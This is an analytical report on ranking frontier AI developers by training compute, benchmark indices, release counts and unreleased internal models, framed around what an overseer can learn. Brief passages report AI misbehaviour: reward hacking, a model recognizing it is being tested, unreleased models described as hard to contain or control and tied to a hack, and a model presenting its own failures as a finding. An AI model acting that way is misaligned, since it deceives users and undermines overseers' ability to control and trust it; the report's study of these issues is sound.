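Anthropic's statement of December 4, 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute, many of which were too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and 机器之心 adds that many used far less. These figures include reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification on social media.

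In a comment under that post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, explains how an outside estimate could miss by so much. Nesov had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. After the disclosure, Nesov's new guess was 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The formula gives:

- before: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion tokens ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
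- after: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion tokens ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The number of parameters affects training compute twice, because a larger model is also trained on more tokens. Cutting parameters by less than a third and halving the tokens per parameter is therefore enough to reduce compute by a factor of 4. For a closed model, neither number is public.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, so the disclosure doesn't show that its best models used less than that. Still, Kaplan argues more broadly that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent capability gains, and that as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

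Yet Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Both statements can be true because developers use most of their research compute on other things, such as experiments and generating training data. At 16-bit precision and a third of peak speed, Anthropic's estimated December 2025 fleet of 1.19 million H100e could complete 10^26 FLOP in about three days, if all of it could work on one model. SpaceX's AI division, with an estimated 615,000 H100e, would need about four weeks for a run the size of Grok 4's. SpaceX's division put far more of its capacity into a single model, which reflects its strategy more than how advanced it was.

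OpenAI faced the same choice with GPT-5. If it had followed its earlier pattern, the pretraining run would have required about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that this would probably have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. Meanwhile, researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

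### What training compute can tell an overseer

A very large training run is good evidence that a developer has a lot of resources. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips by You's estimate, and only a few companies could set aside that many. An overseer choosing which developers to examine could reasonably start with those companies. But a small run is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's law, yet it scores about the same as GPT-5.

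The problem gets worse with time. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. backslashN worries about the effect on international agreements that rely on monitoring large chip clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers share algorithmic advances openly, on the theory that only monitored clusters would be big enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner.

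Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the new techniques of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of 3, then matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP. Nesov expects the next, larger Claude to need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. On that view, monitoring large clusters would still catch the first developers to reach a new level of capability, but not those who match it a year or two later.

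Pretraining loss would capture some of the efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, called it a much better basis for pacing development than compute alone. But it can't yet be used to rank developers, because each company measures loss on its own data. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, but the difference doesn't mean that Claude is three times better at any task.

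Kaplan has two further objections to using loss as a limit. Developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining, since customers don't buy a model for its loss. A cap on pretraining might also push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what users want. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger models misbehaved less. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four, scored 3.19 for misalignment, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

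The same objection applies to a limit on pretraining FLOP, because a developer could comply while shifting effort to reinforcement learning. An overseer with the power to demand records could learn some of what outsiders have to guess. It could ask for the number of active parameters and training tokens, the compute used in reinforcement learning, and whether a larger model supplied any of the training data.

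## Which developers lead on benchmarks, and by how much?

Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest-scoring models in late 2026, and the difference between them is smaller than the margin of error. Google is close behind, and led one of the main rankings until November. SpaceX's AI division and Meta were five or six months behind the leader in September.

Ranking models by test results avoids the guesswork of estimating training compute, but it still requires choosing tests and deciding how to combine their results. Epoch AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the voting site Arena make these choices differently, so they sometimes disagree about which developer leads.

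### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being useful once the leading models all score close to 100%. Its replacement is harder, but older models may never have taken it, which makes long comparisons difficult. The ECI gets around this with item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adapted the idea to AI models, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

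expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability is the model's ECI. Difficulty belongs to the benchmark and uses the same scale, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150, the formula gives:

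1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72%

WeirdML, a machine-learning test, has the same difficulty as ARC-AGI but a slope of 0.08. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to raise its WeirdML score from 20% to 80%, compared with about 13 for ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. Roughly, a benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. The fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each number. The published ECI is the mean of that range, with a 90% interval around it. A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to get an ECI.

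The raw scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Those two scores have no margin of error by definition, and every other model's margin of error is the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

The index is least precise among the leaders, where scores are closest. On ARC-AGI, the formula predicts 96.4% for a model with an ECI of 161 and 97.0% for one with 162, a difference that a few lucky answers could erase. Only the hardest tests still separate the leaders, whose ECI intervals extend about three points in each direction.

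### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis picks nine tests and takes a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a quarter of the total to each of four categories:

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
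| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. AA-Omniscience contains 3,000 factual questions, and a third of its weight depends on how often a model that lacks the answer makes one up. Artificial Analysis tests all models under the same conditions, which makes its results easier to compare than those developers publish about their own models.

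The weights Artificial Analysis gives to each test are a matter of judgment, and they can decide a close race. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives AutomationBench scores of 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 41.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If Artificial Analysis got the same results, Google's 12.5-point lead would add 0.6 points to its overall score relative to OpenAI's, because the test counts for 5%. GPT-6 Astra led by 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which counts for 15%, so that lead would offset 0.5 points of Google's gain.

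Artificial Analysis also replaces tests as models master them, so scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 in June 2026, when the index had ten tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the same model scored 60 on nine tests in July. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 65 in November, but the similarity to the June score doesn't mean that Anthropic had made no progress.

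### Arena's votes

Arena relies on the public. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns millions of these votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

In March 2026 Anthropic's rating was 1,503 and OpenAI's was 1,481. A gap of 22 points gives:

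1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 53%

People would therefore have preferred Anthropic's answer about 53 times in 100. Distinguishing an edge that small from chance takes around 1,000 direct comparisons. Arena has plenty of votes, so the lead could well be real, but few users would notice it.

Votes also measure something different from test scores. People can judge more easily whether an answer is clear and pleasant to read than whether it is correct. On July 7, 2026, Fable 5 was first in Arena's text, coding and agent rankings, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Google was 7th for text and OpenAI 10th, although the ECI had an OpenAI model within a point of Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second in the agent ranking, where models carry out multi-step tasks. The ECI doesn't include Arena's rankings, because Epoch AI leaves out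 Elo ratings and uses only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1.

### From points to months

An ECI gap is easier to understand as time. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. An earlier fit gave about 15. At either rate, one point equals about 25 days of progress.

| Developer | Best model on September 1, 2026 | ECI (90% interval) | Behind the leader |
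|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | Under 1 month |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 4 to 5 months |
| SpaceX's AI division | Grok 4.6 (August) | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | About 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | About 6 months |

Meta's gap is the largest of the five:

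7.3 points ÷ 15 points a year × 12 months ≈ 5.8 months

The intervals for Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.2 don't overlap, so Meta was almost certainly behind. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the gap was probably between three and nine months. OpenAI reached 155.1 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, nearly eight months before Meta released Muse Spark 1.2. This gap in release dates is about two months longer than the middle of that range because nobody beat Fable 5's score between June and August.

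OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro trailed Fable 5 by 0.8 points, equivalent to 19 days, which is well inside the error bars. On the same assumptions, Fable 5 had about a 60% chance of being the better model, and GPT-5.5 Pro could have been anywhere from three months ahead to four months behind. The true range may be narrower, because both scores come from one fit and their errors are probably correlated.

Six months is a short delay for an industry, but it can separate models with quite different uses and risks. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete about half the time. If that relationship still held in September, Fable 5 could manage tasks nearly three times as long as Muse Spark 1.2 could.

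### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 had the highest ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. First place has changed hands 17 times since then, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median lead was about seven weeks. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

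These figures are for individual models, and companies hold the lead for much longer. Sorting Epoch AI's September scores by release date also gives 17 changes of leading model, but in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another. From September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI led for all but about six weeks, when Google led briefly with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder takes the quick turnover as a sign of fiercer competition, and the gaps have indeed become small, but for most of those 21 months the other developers were catching up with OpenAI.

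Some of the 17 changes in first place may not be real, since the new leader's margin was less than a point in four of them. First place is therefore a poor basis for choosing which company to supervise. An overseer who used it would have switched companies nine times in 27 months, sometimes because of differences that the index can't reliably measure.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro swapped places between versions of the index. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 had taken the lead by 161 to 160, which put Anthropic on top for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table behind Epoch AI's analysis of leads shows GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September scores, Fable 5 leads again by 162.5 to 161.7.

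This could happen even if both models' own results stayed the same, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in. For example, if a new model does unexpectedly badly on a benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty rises, and so do the scores of the models that did well on it.

GPT-5.6 Sol moved further. In July, The Decoder reported that it led the ECI, ahead of Fable 5 at 161 and Claude Opus 5 at 159. By September it had fallen to fourth with 161.1, behind Opus 5 at 161.6.

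### The standing in November and December 2026

All three leading developers released stronger models in the fall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are now roughly tied for the highest score on the ECI. Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index in November with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

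OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best overall result on another benchmark, GDPx, but did badly at software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark's 206 tasks, which come from 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, biology, finance and AI research. They judged Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive", and called Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement that was still overrated.

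Results on individual tests are just as mixed. The scores in Hindustan Times come from before GPT-6.2, so OpenAI's entry is the older GPT-6 Astra:

| Benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE (programming) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

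Meta remains well behind on general ability. Its Muse Wonder, released in October, scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, 21 points below Fable 5.2, though a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, also exists. In November Meta targeted a different market with Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive tasks. The best guide to SpaceX's AI division is still Grok 4.6's September score, which put it slightly ahead of Meta, but their intervals overlap almost completely.

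Anthropic and OpenAI therefore rank highest, with Google close behind and Meta and SpaceX's AI division further back. The order within each group is uncertain. This ranking covers only models that outsiders can test, and developers also have stronger internal ones.

### How test conditions change the result

Which model leads on a benchmark can depend on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 tests interactive reasoning by placing models in small game-like environments without telling them the rules. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI therefore leads by 21 points when comparing each company's best published result, while Anthropic leads by about 9 points when both models use the standard setup.

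The adapter preserves a model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, argues that this isn't unfair in itself, because products such as ChatGPT may work that way in normal use. It objects to the chart OpenAI published with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which compared an adapted score of 99.9% with the scores of older models tested under less favorable conditions. The standard setup is better for ranking developers, while the adapted one better shows what customers or criminals could do with the model.

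A model's score also depends on how much reasoning it does. The testing firm Vals.ai ran Claude Opus 5 on a programming benchmark at five effort levels. The Decoder reports that the score rose from 76.7% at the lowest level to 89.8% at the middle one, then fell to about 88% at the top two, where the model tends to write overcomplicated solutions. This 13-point spread is larger than the gap between Anthropic and Google on FrontierSWE.

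Safeguards can also affect a score. Fable 5 has the same base model as Anthropic's Mythos 5, but filters redirect some requests on topics such as biology and cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that this happened in about 8% of tasks, according to The Decoder. A score that includes the effect of the filters is useful to a customer comparing products, but an overseer worried about theft or misuse would want to know what the model can do without the filters.

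### Choosing which results to publish

Developers have sometimes improved their rankings by testing many versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), a critique of Arena, showed this and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best of 27 variants raises the score even if they are all equally good. If random error in the ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average, nearly as much as the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026.

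Meta had also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which differed from the public release. Arena tightened its policies afterward, in April 2025, but defended private testing as useful to developers and users.

Other rankings have their own protections. Epoch AI uses some scores from developers' reports and acknowledges that companies may pick flattering ones. To offset this, it also runs tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish bad scores as well as good ones. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 657 AutomationBench tasks, so developers can't train on the exact questions. None of this stops developers from training models on similar tasks, which Epoch AI warns can make the ECI overestimate some models.

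### What one number hides

A single score works well if a model that is good at one thing is usually good at everything else, which is mostly but not entirely true. When Epoch AI analyzed how benchmark results vary between models, the largest pattern was general ability. Epoch AI nicknamed the second largest "Claudiness" because Claude models showed it so strongly. They were good at long tasks with software tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. A single score averages out these differences.

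Such profiles change over time. Mathematics was no longer a weak point for Anthropic by June 2026. Its Fable 5 model scored 87% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 88% on the fourth, according to ProPakistani. But models still perform unevenly across tasks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked 28 models on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office tasks, GPT-5.5 came third overall and first in customer service, but 20th on tasks in Microsoft Teams. Mistral Medium 3.5 came 18th overall but fourth on email.

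Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These are more useful to an overseer than a general score, because each danger depends on a particular skill. A model could rank fifth overall and still be the best at breaking into computer systems. The general ECI would not show this, because it leaves out most of the cybersecurity benchmarks.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

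Benchmark tasks have to be easy to grade, which excludes much professional work. Epoch AI therefore gave leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65%.

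That figure is the average share of grading checklist items that the models satisfied. It doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job, because the items they missed were often the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information for the chart to be readable. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

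The tie had ended by the next month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two have roughly equal ECI scores, so the index did not predict this 17-point difference. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

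All the tasks in Epoch AI's test come from a single research organization, so the gap may not hold for other kinds of work. On Kan and colleagues' GDPx, which uses tasks from specialists in 11 fields, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.2. But Epoch AI's test is more useful for oversight in one respect, because it shows whether a model can plan and carry out research, including AI research, without a person fixing its mistakes. On those research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to stick with their first attempt.

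The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a problem for benchmarks graded by AI models, including AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis divides the grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce favoritism toward any one of them, but this wouldn't correct a bias that all three share.

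## What do counts of released models miss?

A count of released models doesn't show how good each model is, and it leaves out unreleased models. OpenAI ranks first by both notable models and capability records, but Alibaba ranks third by notable models and has no capability records. Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored well above its best public one, so even a perfect ranking of released models could put the wrong developer first.

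### How a model gets counted

Stanford University's annual AI Index counts "notable" AI models, using Epoch AI's database. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, the best result so far on a recognized benchmark, or historical importance. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Epoch AI's staff can also add models at their discretion.

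Many of the models that pass these tests are not frontier models. For example, a weather-forecasting model that sets a record in its field adds one to the total, just as GPT-5 does.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6%, and universities working alone made one. The chapter credits 50 models to the United States and 30 to China, using a February 12, 2026 snapshot of Epoch AI's database. Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gives 59 and 35, probably because Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models. The ratio is about 1.7 to 1 in both cases. A model with authors in two countries can count for both.

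The table shows the February snapshot's figures by organization beside the number of times each developer released a model that beat every earlier score on the ECI. These records come from sorting Epoch AI's scores by release date. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored close together, so the comparison between them uses the September 2026 scores.

| Developer | Notable models, 2025 | ECI records, 2025 | ECI records, January–August 2026 |
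|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| Google | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| SpaceX's AI division (then xAI) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Alibaba was well ahead of Anthropic in the number of notable models in 2025, and Meta had fewer than Tsinghua University and the Korean company LG, which had four each. But only OpenAI and Google had any records that year.

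A developer can raise its count by releasing many variants of a model. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which score 150, 146 and 141 on the ECI, but only GPT-5 set a record. Epoch AI tries to limit this effect in its database by preferring the version of a model that used the most compute, but it also includes other versions that are notable on their own. A company with a very popular app can probably get a small model past the million-user test just by putting it in the app.

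Counting records doesn't remove the problem entirely. Four of OpenAI's seven records belong to Pro versions, which use more compute on each answer. Without those versions, OpenAI would have six records and Google and Anthropic would have two each. Anthropic's extra record would belong to Claude Opus 4.7, which beat GPT-5.4 by 0.1 points and would have led for a week. Claude Opus 4.6 missed a record by 0.3 points because OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day. Both margins are well within the error bars, so one record more or less for Anthropic means very little. OpenAI has the most records with or without the Pro versions.

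### How often developers release a flagship

Another way to avoid counting variants is to count only flagships, meaning generally available models that were better than anything their developer had released before. Same-day releases count as one. The release dates up to mid-June 2026 come mostly from Epoch AI's table. For the fall, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives September 22 for Claude Opus 5.5 and November 9 for Claude Fable 5.2, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) gives September 3 for GPT-6 Astra.

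| Developer | Flagships in 2025 | Flagships in 2026, to December 5 | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 7 | One every 8 weeks |
| OpenAI | 4 | 6 | One every 10 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | At least 2 | At least 3 | One every 20 weeks |
| Meta | At least 1 | At least 3 | One every 25 weeks |
| SpaceX's AI division | At least 2 | At least 2 | One every 25 weeks |

OpenAI's total could be off by one or two. It excludes GPT-5.1 because that model scored 0.2 points below GPT-5, but it includes GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the September scores put it slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro.

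Anthropic and OpenAI release flagships at least twice as often as the others, but their models don't necessarily improve twice as fast. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 7 points more than the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly half a year of progress at the industry's usual rate. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 four weeks after GPT-5.3 Codex, and it scored 0.4 points more.

How often a developer releases models affects its place in the rankings. If a company releases a flagship every 20 weeks, its best public model is on average 10 weeks old. If it releases one every 8 weeks, the average age is 4 weeks. Two companies with identical research progress would then look about six weeks apart, or 1.6 ECI points, which is more than the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026.

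### Models that stay inside the company

Developers also have models stronger than any they have released. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) described unreleased models at both companies that are "far more powerful" than their public ones. The report relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

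In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that the stronger models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly.

The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is vague, but there is firmer evidence. As Mills points out, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 150 years. Ten days after the Axios report, Anthropic published scores for three internal models on its own version of the ECI. 机器之心 gives the figures:

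| Model | Date (2026) | Status | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Released | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | Released | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | Unreleased | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Released | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | Unreleased | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Released | 179.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | Released | 176.4 |
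| Internal model | November | Unreleased | 186.3 |

Anthropic's September internal model outscored the flagship that the company released in November. Its November internal model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, more than twice the difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. (That last comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's model in its public one.)

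Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. At that rate, a 6.9-point gap equals three to four months of progress. At the slower rate of about 13.6 points a year that Anthropic measured before its Mythos models, it would equal about six months.

OpenAI's evidence is harder to interpret because it consists only of pretraining loss. Its unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. The difference between the two models therefore amounts to a little over two months of recent progress:

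(0.761 − 0.732) ÷ 0.156 per year × 12 months ≈ 2.2 months

This covers only pretraining, and reinforcement learning could widen or narrow the internal model's lead. Zvi also notes that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact.

### From possession to release

The delay between having a model and releasing it varies a lot, and in some cases no release ever follows.

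OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but the version listed in Epoch AI's table came out 117 days later, on April 16, 2025. In the meantime, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the ECI and held it for about three weeks. OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, so the April score doesn't prove that the December model was already better than Google's.

Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but refused to release it publicly until it had safeguards for the model's hacking abilities. Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters, followed on June 9. The full delay was longer. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

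Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, while it was holding Mythos back. A comment on the LessWrong post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes Anthropic's own assessment, which put Opus 4.7 only about one point above the trend of its models before Mythos. Anyone tracking public releases would have seen Anthropic progressing at its usual pace.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a shorter delay. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on August 10 that OpenAI had put off the release. OpenAI had been unable to rule out critical cybersecurity risks. Customers got the model on September 3, but Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first limited the most powerful cybersecurity features to trusted testers. The public version was therefore less capable than the model OpenAI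 had, at least at cybersecurity tasks.

Counts of released models miss models that developers use only internally, which can still help them build the next ones. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described one unreleased model, "Model 2", as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, and said staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release the model and routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell.

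### How delays distort a ranking

A developer that holds back a finished model for safety testing looks weaker than it is, because outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer without such a model. At a growth rate of 14 ECI points a year, a four-month delay makes a developer appear 4.7 points weaker. In September 2026 Google was 5.4 points behind Anthropic, so a delay of that length could have accounted for most of the gap, though there is no public evidence that it did.

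Mythos shows how a ranking of released models could have the wrong leader. GPT-5.4 Pro was first on the ECI from March 5 to April 23, 2026, with a score of 157.9. 机器之心 reports that Mythos Preview and Fable 5 had the same pretraining loss, 0.250, and Fable 5 scored 161.0 in the same table. If Mythos Preview was nearly as good as Fable 5, Anthropic probably had a better model than GPT-5.4 Pro throughout those seven weeks. But Anthropic wasn't necessarily the true leader, because OpenAI also had unreleased models, including one similar to Mythos that it was finalizing in early April for a small group of companies.

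Nobody outside the two companies can say today whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the more capable model, because Anthropic has published a capability score for its best internal model and OpenAI hasn't, and the two measure loss on different data. If either company kept its strongest models for internal use, public rankings would stop tracking the frontier at all.

Internal models can do harm before they are released, so oversight that begins at release can come too late. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

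### Disclosures that would correct the ranking

The most useful correction would be a dated capability score for each developer's best internal model, using the same tests and settings as for its public models. It would also help to know when training finished, when staff began using the model and when customers got access. Analysts could then rank developers by their internal models as well as their released ones.

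Anthropic comes closest to this. Since Mythos Preview, it has included its version of the ECI in system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. It gave the results only as a graph, so abstatisticalconsulting had to read the values off it for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Kaplan's article in December extended the series to unreleased models. But the index uses some of Anthropic's private benchmarks, so outsiders can't reproduce it or compare its scores directly with Epoch AI's. Fable 5, for example, scores 169.9 on Anthropic's index and 162.5 on Epoch AI's.

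OpenAI has published the loss of 13 released models and one internal model. Pachocki acknowledged that this shows competitors where the company stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The same commercial concern limits what others can reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

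Dates are a particular weakness because so far they come from the companies themselves. When Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model from November to January, Tech Trenches objected that outsiders had not seen the original schedule and would not see when training started. A company could present an ordinary technical delay as caution. But Anthropic did mention an earlier decision to delay in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, and Tech Trenches accepts that something in the schedule probably changed.

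Outside evaluators with access to company records could check dates and scores. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also proposes regularly publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, according to 机器之心.

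## How concentrated is frontier AI development?

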